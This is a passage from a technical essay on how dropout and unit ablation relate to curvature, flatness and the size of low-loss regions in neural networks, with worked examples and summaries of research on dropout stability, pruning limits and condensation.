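Since the mask treats each unit independently, the product of the changes in two different units also averages to zero. Averaging g·δ + ½δᵀHδ over all masks leaves

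expected cost of dropout ≈ ½ · p/(1−p) · Σ vᵢᵀHᵢᵢvᵢ.

The gradient term disappears because the changes average to zero, so this formula, unlike the ablation formula, doesn't require the network to be at a minimum.

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, derived an equivalent result for deep networks with dropout in every layer. The layers' effects on the loss add up because their dropout masks are independent. Their formula uses the curvature of the loss with respect to the units' outputs, which gives the same number because doubling a unit's output has the same effect on the next layer as doubling its outgoing weights.

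To second order, dropout increases the loss by about p/(1−p)·ΣCᵢ, where Cᵢ is the increase from removing unit i alone. For a given p, the increase from dropout can therefore be calculated from the number of units and their average Cᵢ.

An ablation curve does contain new information if the experimenter leaves the remaining units as they are. When each unit has probability p of removal and there is no rescaling, the expected cost is about

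p·ΣCᵢ + ½p²·Σ vᵢᵀHᵢⱼvⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different units. The rescaling in dropout is what eliminates these cross-terms.

A more common way to measure flatness is to add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every parameter. The expected increase in loss is about ½σ²·tr H, where tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of all the curvatures. Gaussian noise moves every weight by the same typical amount, whereas dropout moves each weight in proportion to its size, so the effect of curvature on the loss scales with the squared weights. The trace also stays the same under any rotation of the axes of parameter space, while dropout's effect on the loss depends on how the weights are grouped into units.

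In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) made a similar comparison for models with a single layer of weights, such as logistic regression, but added the noise to the input features instead of the weights. Dropout penalizes each squared weight in proportion to the curvature along it, while Gaussian noise penalizes all squared weights equally.

Dropout can therefore penalize a large weight only slightly if its feature is rare. Dropping the feature changes nothing on examples where it is zero, and does little harm on the others if the model's predictions there are confident. The same reasoning applies to a hidden unit that is rarely active.

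Wager and colleagues also relate these curvatures to the Fisher information, which measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) describes dropout as regularisation that depends on the Fisher information.

### When the second-order formula fails

The formulas assume small changes, but removing a unit changes its outgoing weights by 100 percent. Dropout at p = 0.5 either zeroes or doubles each outgoing weight, so every mask moves the weights exactly as far as setting them all to zero would.

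The second-order formula is exact for a move of any size if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer and the loss is squared error. The output is then linear in the weights that change, and the loss is quadratic in the output. Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021) use this in a calculation in *Dropout in training neural networks*. For a single output and the average squared error, dropout raises the expected loss by exactly p/(1−p) times the average, over the training inputs, of the sum of the squared contributions vᵢhᵢ(x).

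Classifiers usually use a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct answer, and its curvature almost vanishes when the network is confident. Suppose a single unit supplies all the evidence for a yes-or-no answer and gives the correct answer log-odds of 6, which is a probability of 99.75 percent. Dropout at p = 0.5 changes the log-odds to 0 or 12. The loss rises by 0.344 on average, but the formula gives 0.044, about an eighth of that. A confident classifier can therefore have low curvature and still depend heavily on one unit.

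Wager and colleagues found the same pattern in logistic regression. The second-order formula underestimated the increase in loss for very confident predictions and overestimated it for predictions near 50 percent. On a text classification task with about 22,000 features, the formula was accurate for most of training and became slightly less accurate as predictions grew more confident.

When later layers contain ReLU units, the gradient and Hessian can also fail to reflect how much removing a unit raises the loss. Suppose a later ReLU unit receives +1 from one unit and −2 from another. Its total input is −1, so it outputs zero, and small changes to either weight leave the output at zero. The gradient and Hessian therefore include no effect through this unit. But removing the unit that supplies −2 leaves an input of +1, which switches the later unit on.

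Errors in the predicted loss also accumulate as more parameters are deleted. In Le Cun and colleagues' network, the predicted loss stayed close to the actual loss until they had deleted about 800 of its 2,578 parameters, or roughly 30 percent. Beyond that, the cross-terms they had left out mattered more, and so did the higher-order terms, because the deletions had reached larger weights. They first deleted the weights they predicted would raise the loss least, so 30 percent is not a safe limit for random removal.

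Wei and colleagues tested the second-order approximation on a recurrent language model with dropout at p = 0.5 in its hidden layers. Dropout raised the loss by 0.053 on average, and the approximation accounted for more than 80 percent of the rise. But they had trained this model with dropout at the same rate, so its weights had already adapted to it. The approximation might do worse on a network trained without dropout.

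They explain the good fit by averaging. A unit in the next layer adds up many inputs, and random changes in these inputs partly cancel. If 100 units contribute equally, dropout at p = 0.5 changes their total by only about 10 percent, even though each contribution vanishes or doubles. This cancellation doesn't occur if one unit supplies nearly the whole total.

### Rescaling a unit's weights

The rescaling that makes curvature ambiguous in ReLU networks does not affect removal tests, as can be seen from the formula for the loss increase. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights vᵢ by α multiplies Hᵢᵢ by α², which cancels the effect of the smaller vᵢ. The loss increases from mean ablation, resample ablation and dropout also stay the same.

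With input 1, target 1 and squared error, the two-weight network that outputs abx has loss (ab − 1)², where b is the outgoing weight. At a = b = 1, the curvature along b is 2, so removing the unit raises the loss by ½·2·1² = 1. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the curvature along b is 200, and the increase is again ½·200·0.1² = 1. Adding small Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each weight raises the expected loss by about 2σ² at the first point and 100σ² at the second.

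### A ten-unit example

Even without rescaling, curvature and tolerance to removal can come apart. Consider a network with ten linear units. Unit i multiplies the input x by a weight wᵢ, and the output is the sum of vᵢwᵢx. The target is x itself and the inputs satisfy E[x²] = 1, so the average squared error is

L = (Σ vᵢwᵢ − 1)².

Networks A and B are two solutions whose ten incoming weights all equal 1. Network A has outgoing weights v = (1, 0, …, 0), so only the first unit contributes to the output. Network B has vᵢ = 0.1 for every unit, so all ten contribute equally.

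Both networks have 20 parameters. Let g be the gradient of Σ vᵢwᵢ, which has ten entries equal to the wᵢ and ten equal to the vᵢ. At zero loss the Hessian is 2ggᵀ. It has a single positive eigenvalue,

2·(Σwᵢ² + Σvᵢ²),

and the other 19 are zero. The positive one is 2·(10 + 1) = 22 for A and 2·(10 + 0.1) = 20.2 for B. The 19 flat directions are truly flat, since the solutions form a smooth 19-dimensional surface, so the local learning coefficient is ½ for both networks.

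A and B also lie in the same low-loss region. Along the straight line between them, which is 0.95 long, the outgoing weights always add up to 1 and the loss stays at exactly zero.

Removing the working unit from A raises the loss by 1, and removing any other unit leaves it unchanged, so the average increase over the ten units is 0.1. Removing any unit from B lowers the output by a tenth and raises the loss by 0.1² = 0.01. Under dropout at p = 0.5, A outputs either 0 or 2x. The error is x in size either way, so the loss is 1.0, the same as if the network always output zero. For B, the dropout formula gives a loss of ½·1·10·(2·0.1²) = 0.1. Both dropout figures are exact because the loss is quadratic in the outgoing weights.

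| Test | Loss of network A | Loss of network B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit, average over all ten | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Remove five random units, leave the rest unchanged | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Remove five random units, double the rest | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dropout at p = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on all 20 weights | 0.111 | 0.102 |

Gaussian noise raises the loss of the two networks by nearly the same amount, but single-unit ablation and dropout raise A's loss ten times as much as B's because they move A's weights farther. At p = 0.5, dropout moves A's outgoing weights by a distance of 1 and B's by 0.32, the square root of 0.1. The average curvature along these moves is 2 for both networks, so the rise in loss depends only on the squared distance, which is ten times larger for A.

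The second and third tests in the table show how much the result depends on whether the remaining units are rescaled. Removing half the units without changing the rest raises A's loss only twice as much as B's, because B's cross-terms are large and its missing contributions add up. If the contributions of the remaining units are doubled, B recovers completely. B's loss rises under ordinary dropout only because the number of surviving units varies from mask to mask.

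Tolerance to removal can thus vary continuously inside a single region. Halfway along the line between the two networks, the first outgoing weight is 0.55, the other nine are 0.05, and the average loss under dropout is 0.325. The loss without dropout is zero everywhere on this line, so minimising it does not favour any point, whereas training with dropout favours B's end. With ten units, no solution has a lower average loss under dropout than B's 0.1.

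Adjusting the other weights after a deletion, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does, removes the difference. If A loses its working unit, raising the outgoing weight of any idle unit from 0 to 1 restores the output exactly. B can recover by raising each of its nine remaining weights to 1/9. Both solutions therefore have settings that work as well as the original without the missing unit, but plain ablation doesn't find them because it leaves the other weights fixed.

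### Which directions count as units

The result also depends on the choice of units. B's ten units are linear, so applying the same rotation to their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. One such rotation gives the first unit an incoming weight of 3.16 and an outgoing weight of 0.316, and sets all the other weights to zero. Rotation preserves every distance in parameter space, so the top curvature is still 20.2. But the first unit now produces the entire output, so the loss added by dropout rises from 0.1 to 1.0.

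ReLU units restrict this freedom because each one acts on its own total input, and a rotation would mix these totals. An experimenter can still rotate the outputs after the ReLU step, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotate back. Rotating and rotating back without setting a coordinate to zero leaves the network's accuracy unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions in two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18. Removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny. The main difference is therefore that removing a unit concentrates the damage more heavily in particular classes.

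One unit in AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy across 365 kinds of places only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. The Hessian in the formulas for the increase in loss is also an average over the data, so the formulas can give a very small increase for this removal on the full dataset and a large one on a dataset of bedrooms.

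## What tolerance to removal proves about the region, and what it does not

A network's survival after removal might imply that its low-loss region is large, and a large region might imply that the network will survive. Researchers have proved limited versions of the first inference, but the second fails even in very small networks.

### Dropout stability and connected solutions

Training the same network from two random starting points usually gives two solutions that are far apart, with high loss on the straight line between them. In 2018, researchers found that a bent path of almost constant loss often joins such solutions. In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019), Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues explain these paths through tolerance to removal. On the straight line between two of their image classifiers, accuracy fell as low as 10 percent,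 chance level for ten classes.

A solution is ε-dropout stable if it passes the following test for every hidden layer. The experimenter keeps at most half the units in that layer and in each later hidden layer, sets the outputs of the other units in those layers to zero, and rescales the outputs of the kept units by a suitable factor. The solution passes if the loss rises by at most ε for some choice of kept units.

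"Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets" proves that a continuous path joins any two ε-dropout stable solutions of a ReLU network, and that the loss along this path is never more than ε above the higher of the two solutions' losses. If the two losses are equal, both solutions lie in the same low-loss region at tolerance ε.

The path between the two solutions, P and Q, is easiest to follow in a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, each with 512 inputs. The construction relies on common losses being convex in the last layer's weights, which means that on a straight line between two settings of those weights, the loss never exceeds the higher of its two end values.

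1. Starting from P, move the outgoing weights in a straight line until 256 units have none left and the other 256 have their rescaled values. Both ends have low loss, so the whole line does.
2. Overwrite the incoming weights of the 256 silent units with those of the 256 units that Q can manage with. The output does not change, because nothing reads these units yet.
3. Move the outgoing weights in a straight line again, so that P's half fades out while Q's half fades in. Each half works alone, and convexity keeps the loss low in between.
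4. P's half is now silent. Use the spare units to shuffle Q's units into their original positions, then run step 1 backwards for Q.

In deeper networks, the loss is not convex in the earlier layers, so the straight line from a solution to its halved version may pass through high loss. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore work from the last hidden layer downwards. They write a copy of the half-size network into the freed units, so that only changes to the last layer affect the output. This is why their definition requires the later layers to tolerate halving too. If an experimenter halves only an early layer and the network still works, the halved network may lie in a separate low-loss region.

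In Step 2, removal leaves the 256 silent units with 256 × 512 = 131,072 incoming weights that can take any value without affecting the output. This freedom exists at the ablated point but not at P, where the same units still have outgoing weights and changing their incoming weights changes the output. If halving the network raises the loss by 0.05, the ablated point is outside the region at any tolerance below 0.05. The curvature and the local learning coefficient at P describe the immediate surroundings of P, so they need not reflect those 131,072 directions.

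The count is also the same for every dropout-stable network of this shape, and only ε varies, so we can't use the count to rank solutions.

Spare units do not guarantee connected solutions. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for any width, there is a dataset that a network with two hidden units fits perfectly, but on which some perfect solutions of the wider network are not connected to each other. Their own theorem implies that at least one of the wider network's perfect solutions is not dropout stable with ε = 0. A network can therefore have more units than the task requires and still have a solution that cannot do without them.

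### One good mask and typical masks

Dropout stability requires only one good mask, whereas test-time dropout measures how a network performs under typical masks. The one-switch network is dropout stable with ε near zero because a mask that keeps the working switch and nine idle units barely raises the loss. Many random masks, however, delete the switch. Both ten-unit networks compared earlier are also dropout stable with ε = 0, despite their very different losses under random dropout.

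Poor performance under random dropout does not rule out dropout stability, and neither does a failed search for a good mask, unless the search is thorough. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested convolutional networks with three layers of 32 filters on handwritten digits. They drew 20 random masks and reported the best, and the networks were fairly dropout stable even though they had been trained without dropout. There are about 601 million ways to choose half the filters in a layer of 32, so 20 draws can easily miss a good mask if good masks are rare.

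A stronger condition, noise stability, covers typical masks. Kuditipudi and colleagues call a network noise stable if disturbances in one layer fade as they pass through later layers. They prove that in such a network, at least a quarter of random masks keep the loss low, both at the masked network and along the straight line to it from the original network. The proof assumes that no single unit accounts for too large a share of the weights leading into the next layer.

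### Counting working masks

Single-unit tests can give a lower bound on how many masks work if the experimenter runs them on enough different masks. A mask works if the loss under it stays within the tolerance. A network with n removable units has 2ⁿ masks, which form the corners of an n-dimensional cube whose edges join masks that differ in one unit. Each working mask therefore has n neighbors, reached by removing or restoring one unit, and some fraction of them also work. If this fraction averages r over all working masks, the network has at least 2^(rn) working masks.

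This follows from the edge-isoperimetric inequality, which limits how many edges a set of corners can have among its own members. Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, apply the inequality to biology, where the corners are genetic sequences and the edges are single mutations. They define a trait's robustness as the average fraction of mutations that leave it unchanged, and show that this is at most the logarithm of the number of sequences with that trait, divided by the sequence length. They credit Harper with finding the sets that reach the maximum for two-letter sequences, Graham and Hart with the exact value, and Lindsey with the extension to larger alphabets.

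The two-letter case, which applies to masks, has a short proof. Suppose we pick one of the W working masks uniformly at random. Identifying it takes log₂ W bits of information. If we learn the units' states one at a time, each state provides at least as much information as it would if we already knew all the others. In that case, a unit's state would provide one bit if both settings give a working mask, and nothing otherwise. On average, both settings work for rn units, so log₂ W is at least rn.

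With n = 100 and r = 0.6, there are at least 2⁶⁰ working masks, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. This is about one in a trillion of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks, so the bound gives almost no assurance that a random mask will work. The bound is exact if, for example, 40 units are essential and 60 are idle, because the working masks are then the 2⁶⁰ that keep all 40 essential units. We therefore can't tell from a high count whether the removable units are redundant or idle. *Probabilistic Genotype-Phenotype Maps Reveal Mutational Robustness of RNA Folding* describes the biological equivalent, in which some sites of a sequence must stay fixed and the rest can mutate freely.

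The bound uses the fraction of single-unit flips that keep the network working, averaged over all working masks, but ordinary single-unit ablation starts only from the intact network. Suppose a network of 100 units survives the loss of any one of 60 particular units but fails when it loses any two. Single-unit ablation gives a fraction of 0.6, yet only 61 masks work, the intact one and the 60 with one unit removed. From each of those 60, only restoring the missing unit keeps the network working. The true average is therefore about 0.02, and the bound guarantees only four working masks.

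For units in the last hidden layer, the number of working masks also gives a lower bound on the region's dimension, provided the experimenter does not rescale the surviving units. Each mask is then a corner of a cube in the space of outgoing weights. The loss is convex in those weights, so every weighted average of working masks also stays within the tolerance. A k-dimensional slice of the cube contains at most 2ᵏ corners, so 2⁶⁰ working masks must span at least 60 dimensions. The low-loss region therefore contains a convex body with at least rn dimensions.

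This conclusion assumes that every unit has at least one nonzero outgoing weight. Otherwise, removing the unit leaves the parameters unchanged, and many masks describe the same point. The dimension also can't exceed the number of units. A layer of 100 units with 512 inputs each has 51,200 incoming weights, and this dimension doesn't measure how much those weights can change around the original solution without hurting performance.

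### Sampling near-optimal models with dropout

Some researchers use removal to explore the region instead of measuring its size. In *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within ε of the best model's. This set resembles a low-loss region but does not have to be connected. They apply random masks to a trained network, keep the versions whose loss stays within ε, and check how often these disagree about individual cases. If the models disagree about a loan applicant, the decision depends on an arbitrary choice between models that are almost equally good.

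For linear regression, Hsu and colleagues can bound the probability that a masked model stays in the set. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale, so that the loss rises by the squared distance from the solution in every direction. Zeroing each weight with probability p, without rescaling, moves the solution by an average squared distance of p times the sum of its squared weights. If that sum is at most M, the average rise in loss is at most pM. A nonnegative quantity with that average exceeds ε with probability at most pM/ε, so

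probability of staying within ε ≥ 1 − pM/ε.

With M = 1, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.01, at least 90 percent of masks give a near-optimal model. A ridge penalty of strength λ, which discourages large weights, multiplies pM by 1 + λ.

The bound for neural networks is much looser. It covers Gaussian dropout, which multiplies weights by random factors with mean 1 and variance α, and it grows with the product of α and the width of the widest layer. Hsu and colleagues tested networks with a hidden layer of 1,000 units on six tabular datasets, with α up to 0.6. At that value the product reaches 600, so the bound guarantees little, even though accuracy changed by no more than 1 percent.

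Hsu and colleagues found that, at the same loss limit, the dropout versions disagreed with one another more than networks retrained from scratch did in most cases. Some directions in the low-loss region therefore change a network's predictions, unlike the directions that only rescale its weights. Generating the dropout versions was also 29 to 306 times faster than retraining.

Dropout cannot show how far the region extends. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that it may find only models close to the original, and that retraining can explore more when the space of possible models is very large. An adversarial search that changed the weights to force disagreement found more of the region than dropout did, but took over a thousand times as much computation. The fraction of masks that stay within ε also does not measure the region's volume, because dropout does not sample the surrounding parameter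 space evenly.

### Pruning limits from the size of the region

The most direct link between the region's dimensions and removal involves removing individual weights rather than units. In *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask what share of a network's D weights must remain to keep the loss within ε. They approximate the low-loss region by an ellipsoid with radius rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) in a direction with curvature λᵢ.

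Keeping k weights and setting the rest to zero confines the network to a k-dimensional flat subspace. Zhang and colleagues use a theorem about when a randomly oriented subspace meets a cone. In ordinary space, two planes through a point share a line, but two lines through it usually share nothing else, because their dimensions add up to less than three. In high dimensions, the chance of meeting jumps from almost zero to almost one when the subspace's dimension plus an effective dimension of the cone passes D. Applied to the ellipsoid as seen from the pruned network, this gives

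smallest share of weights to keep ≈ 1 − (1/D) Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²),

where R is the distance between the original and the pruned network. A direction in which the region extends much farther than R adds almost 1 to the sum, and a direction in which it is much narrower adds almost nothing. The formula therefore roughly counts the directions in which the region is wide compared with the distance moved.

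Suppose a network has 100 weights and its solution fills a region with a radius of 10 in 90 directions and 0.1 in the other ten. The network must keep about 11 percent of its weights if pruning moves it a distance of 1, but about 55 percent if pruning moves it a distance of 10, even though the region is the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small weights matter as much as flatness, which also explains why deleting the smallest weights works well.

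They tested the formula on eight combinations of image classifier and dataset. It predicted that the networks would need a minimum of between 0.8 and 3.9 percent of their weights, and the measured values were between 0.8 and 4.3 percent. The largest gap was 0.54 percentage points, for a network that needed 2.0 percent of its weights instead of the predicted 1.5, about a third more. In three cases the average measured value was slightly below the predicted minimum, which could not happen if the prediction were a strict lower limit.

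The agreement also depends on how Zhang and colleagues trained the networks. They added a penalty that pushes most weights close to zero, so deleting those weights barely moves the network in parameter space. They state that their lower and upper limits move apart when the removed weights are not small. The theorem assumes a randomly oriented subspace, whereas real pruning always sets particular weights to zero.

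Inferring the number of wide directions from a successful pruning requires the same assumption. Without it, one successful deletion of many weights shows only that the region, if connected, reaches that one point, which it could do through a narrow tube.

### Why a large region does not guarantee tolerance

Ablation tends to move a network in directions that are not flat. If a network fits its training data perfectly under squared error, any change to its output on a training input raises the loss. When a unit feeds the output directly, shrinking its outgoing weights by 1 percent removes 1 percent of its contribution to the output, so the loss stays flat only if that contribution is zero on every training input. If every unit in the layer contributes something on the training data, then no unit's removal follows a flat direction, even if the network has millions of them. Many flat directions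 require compensating changes in other units, which ablation does not make.

Removing a unit can also move the weights beyond the low-loss region. Suppose two units produce the same output, and the loss is (v₁ + v₂ − 1)², where v₁ and v₂ are their outgoing weights. Every point with v₁ + v₂ = 1 is a solution, and the low-loss region is a straight band of constant width around that line. At the solution (0.5, 0.5), removing either unit raises the loss by 0.25. At (5, −4), removing the first unit raises it by 25 and removing the second raises it by 16. The curvature is the same at both solutions. At a loss tolerance of 0.01, the region extends only 0.1 from each solution along either axis, but removal moves the weights by 0.5 at the first solution and by 5 or 4 at the second.

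A single unit may also be a bottleneck. If a layer has 1,000 identical units whose outputs all pass through one unit in the next layer, the identical units supply 999 flat directions and the network still works without any one of them, but removing the unit they all feed destroys the solution. Some large language models break when a single weight is removed.

Trained networks can also lie in a connected low-loss region without tolerating the removal of units. In *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021) prove that low-loss paths exist under a weaker condition than dropout stability. At each layer, a smaller network trained on the outputs of some subset of at least half the units must be able to reach low loss. This condition is weaker because it allows new weights from that layer to the output, whereas dropout stability allows only a rescaling of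 the remaining units.

They compared the two conditions on networks trained without dropout. One was a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 500 units, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the removal test, they tried 200 random ways of removing half the units, tuned the rescaling factor for each, and kept the best result. Removing half the units only from layers near the output did little harm, but the loss rose sharply when the first few layers were included. As a result, loss was high along the path that relies on dropout stability, while it stayed close to zero along the path with retrained weights.

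These solutions lie in one connected region and still fail a removal test, so failure under ablation is not evidence that two solutions belong to separate regions. The path between them has only one dimension, so it does not show how wide the region is around it.

### The effect of width

Wider networks tolerate removal better, partly for reasons unrelated to the particular solution they learned. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Shevchenko and Mondelli, 2020) proves this for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. In its model with one hidden layer, the output is the average of the units' contributions. If M units remain after removal and those units are suitably rescaled, the loss changes by at most a constant times √(log M / M), plus a term that vanishes for small training steps. The original number of units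 does not affect the main term, which is about seven times smaller with 10,000 remaining units than with 100.

The proof treats the trained units as if they were nearly independent draws from one distribution. The network's output is then like the result of an opinion poll, which changes little when 5,000 people are asked instead of 10,000. The result holds for typical masks, provided the experimenter fixes the mask before training, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues need only one mask that works. It does not cover masks chosen by inspecting the trained network and removing its most important units.

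The theorem applies only when training uses each example once and, in deeper networks, the first and last layers stay fixed. Its constant can also be enormous, because with one hidden layer it grows exponentially with the cube of the training time. Shevchenko and Mondelli trained all layers in their experiments and still found that the damage shrank steadily as width increased.

They removed the second half of the units in every layer. With 3,200 units per layer, the error on handwritten digits rose from under 2 percent to about 3 percent. At 12,800 units per layer, the increase depended on the task and the depth:

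| Task | Layers | Rise in error after removing half the units (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.35 |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 3.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues found less tolerance than Shevchenko and Mondelli did at similar widths. Their networks with two hidden layers needed about 2,000 units per layer to be dropout stable on handwritten digits, and 3,000 were far from enough on CIFAR-10. The two groups trained differently, which may explain the gap. Shevchenko and Mondelli scaled the updates so that the weights would move substantially at any width, and for CIFAR-10 they used image features from a network already trained on other photographs. They also stopped training at a plateau, where the CIFAR-10 training loss was still 0.415. Nguyen and colleagues used ordinary updates and kept training after the network had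 classified every training image correctly.

Shevchenko and Mondelli also measured the change in loss before training, and it fell with width at roughly the same rate as in the trained networks. An untrained network is not a solution, so this part of the tolerance comes from averaging over many units rather than from a large low-loss region.

Width is therefore a confounder in comparisons between networks of different sizes. Widening a single hidden layer with 512 inputs from 800 to 3,200 units adds more than 1.2 million incoming weights. Hebbar's count of flat directions rises by at least as much, as long as the parameters outnumber the training outputs. The wider network would have more flat directions and tolerate removal better even if the two properties were unrelated among networks of equal width.

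## How training with dropout changes the reading

Training with dropout lowers a network's average loss over random masks, and test-time dropout measures the same average. A network trained this way will therefore tend to pass the test whatever region its solution is in, and even a network that memorises its data can learn to withstand the removal of units. Scores from networks trained with and without dropout therefore aren't comparable.

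Dropout training spreads the output over more units, which creates redundancy, and moves the network to places where the loss is flatter. Redundancy alone can change the result of a removal test. In the ten-unit example, going from network A to network B cut the loss under dropout tenfold, while the top curvature fell only from 22 to 20.2.

### The penalty hidden in dropout training

Zhang and Xu, in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, work out what dropout training minimises when dropout acts on the last hidden layer and the loss L is half the average squared error. The cost formula for test-time dropout is exact in this case. If cⱼ(xᵢ) = vⱼhⱼ(xᵢ) is the contribution of unit j to the output on training input xᵢ, the formula gives

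average loss under dropout = L + R₁, where R₁ = p/(1−p) · (1/2n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cⱼ(xᵢ)².

R₁ acts as a penalty added to the ordinary loss, and it equals the rise in loss that test-time dropout would cause on the training data at the same p.

Real training also takes steps of finite size. Gradient descent with step size ε closely follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on the original loss plus ε/4 times the squared length of the gradient. For dropout, this gives a second penalty, R₂, which is ε/4 times the average over masks of the gradient's squared length. Unlike R₁, R₂ vanishes as the step size shrinks. Stochastic gradient descent without dropout has no counterpart to R₁, since all its extra penalties vanish with the step size.

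To check the result, Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Some used dropout, and others used an explicit R₁ term in the loss instead. Both kinds reached over 88 percent accuracy on new images, compared with 79 percent for a network with neither. They also ended with almost the same values of L and R₁, so the networks with the explicit term should tolerate dropout about equally well, even though training never removed any of their units. R₂ on its own improved accuracy only marginally.

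### How dropout produces copies

A network with two hidden units that must output 2 on each of two training inputs can do so in several ways:

| Unit 1's contributions | Unit 2's contributions | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 8 |
| 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 8 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 4 |

A single working unit, two identical units, and two specialists that each handle one input all fit perfectly, so the ordinary loss does not distinguish between them. The dropout penalty R₁ is half as large for the two identical units as for the other two solutions. Zhang and Xu make a similar argument for ReLU units. Wherever two units' contributions cancel, they add to the penalty without improving the fit, so the penalty pushes the units' incoming weights to become parallel. Zhang and Xu call this alignment condensation.

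In a network with 1,000 hidden units that fitted a curve of one variable, the incoming weights gathered on a few directions when dropout removed 10 percent of the units at each step. Without dropout, the weights stayed close to their starting values and the fitted curve oscillated much more. Stochastic gradient descent with batches of two examples produced no significant alignment, so noise alone does not seem to be the cause. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct weight directions per unit in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

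In another run, a network trained without dropout for 200,000 steps, until its loss was small. Turning on dropout then moved it from that solution to one with aligned weights. Adding R₁ instead had the same effect.

A theorem for ReLU networks with one input helps explain this move. If a network fits the data perfectly but its curve switches between bending upwards and downwards more often than the data require, an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can lower R₁ while keeping the fit perfect. The penalty can thus move a network along flat directions of the ordinary loss, as it does on the line from A to B. However, a network trained with dropout on a single data point showed no alignment.

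Aligned units add flat directions, as the twenty copied switches did, and can also make a network more tolerant of having units removed. Tolerance and the number of flat directions could therefore rise together across networks trained at different dropout rates, even if they were unrelated among networks trained at the same rate.

### Flatter solutions

Zhang and Xu also compared the flatness of solutions trained with and without dropout in four kinds of network. They picked a random direction in parameter space, scaled it to match the size of the weights in each layer or filter, and recorded the loss as they moved along it. In all four, the loss rose more slowly around the solution trained with dropout.

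| Network and task | Units removed in training | Test accuracy without dropout | Test accuracy with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 20% and 50% in its two hidden layers | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| VGG-9, 2,048 CIFAR-10 images | 20% | 59.2% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 images | 20% | 34.1% | 54.7% |
| Small transformer, translation with 2,048 examples | 10% | 34.7% | 49.3% |

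The evidence is easier to interpret for the first two networks, which fitted their training data almost perfectly with or without dropout. The ResNet and the transformer did not reach zero training error with dropout, so their comparisons are between solutions that fit the data to different degrees. The ResNet measurement also covered the weights of only one convolutional layer.

The curvature along a random direction is a poor measure of how many directions are flat. In a space of D dimensions, a random direction has a squared component of about 1/D along each principal direction, so the curvature along it is close to the average of all the curvatures. If all the curvatures start out equal, halving each one changes this average by the same amount as making half of the directions completely flat.

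Zhang and Xu prove that the penalty reduces the sum of the curvatures, at least initially. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. If such a network fits the data perfectly and R₁ has a nonzero gradient at that point, minimising L + R₁ initially reduces the average squared gradient of the output. At a perfect fit, this average equals the sum of the curvatures.

The theorem doesn't determine how far the squared gradient falls. In the two-weight network with output abx, one training example with input and target 1, and p = 0.5, the penalty is ½(ab)². Minimising ½(ab − 1)² + ½(ab)² with very small steps ends at ab = ½ and leaves a² − b² unchanged. The squared gradient a² + b² falls from 2 to 1 when training starts from a = b = 1, but only from 100.01 to 99.995 when it starts from a = 10 and b = 0.1. Since R₁ is the same for all rescaled versions of a network,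 it cannot favour the balanced one.

An earlier explanation is that noise from the random masks helps training reach flat solutions. In *Dropout in training neural networks*, Zhang and colleagues took 3,000 samples of the parameters or gradients near the end of training. Along each principal direction of this noise, they measured how far the network could move before its loss doubled. The noise was strongest in the directions where this distance was shortest, which might help training escape from narrow regions. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because training in the later experiments also reached flat solutions with the explicit R₁ penalty and no masks.

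In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) measured the width of the low-loss region at different dropout rates. They model low-loss parameter settings as a collection of intersecting "wedges", each extending far in many directions and only a short way in the others. Nearly every random direction from a point on a wedge has some component along the short directions, so the loss rises at about the same rate in all random directions, and the surroundings look like a tunnel.

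In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, higher dropout rates widened the tunnels, but the effect disappeared when the rate was too high. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and penalties on large weights also widened them, so a wide tunnel is not specific to dropout. Fort and Jastrzebski acknowledge that these observations do not directly confirm their model. They also measured the width of the region rather than its number of long directions, and a wedge can widen without gaining long directions.

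### Features and units

Dropout can also change what each unit represents. A network often represents more features (properties of its input) than it has units. It does this through superposition, in which each feature is a direction spread over several units and several features share the same units. Removing a unit then slightly damages many features instead of deleting one.

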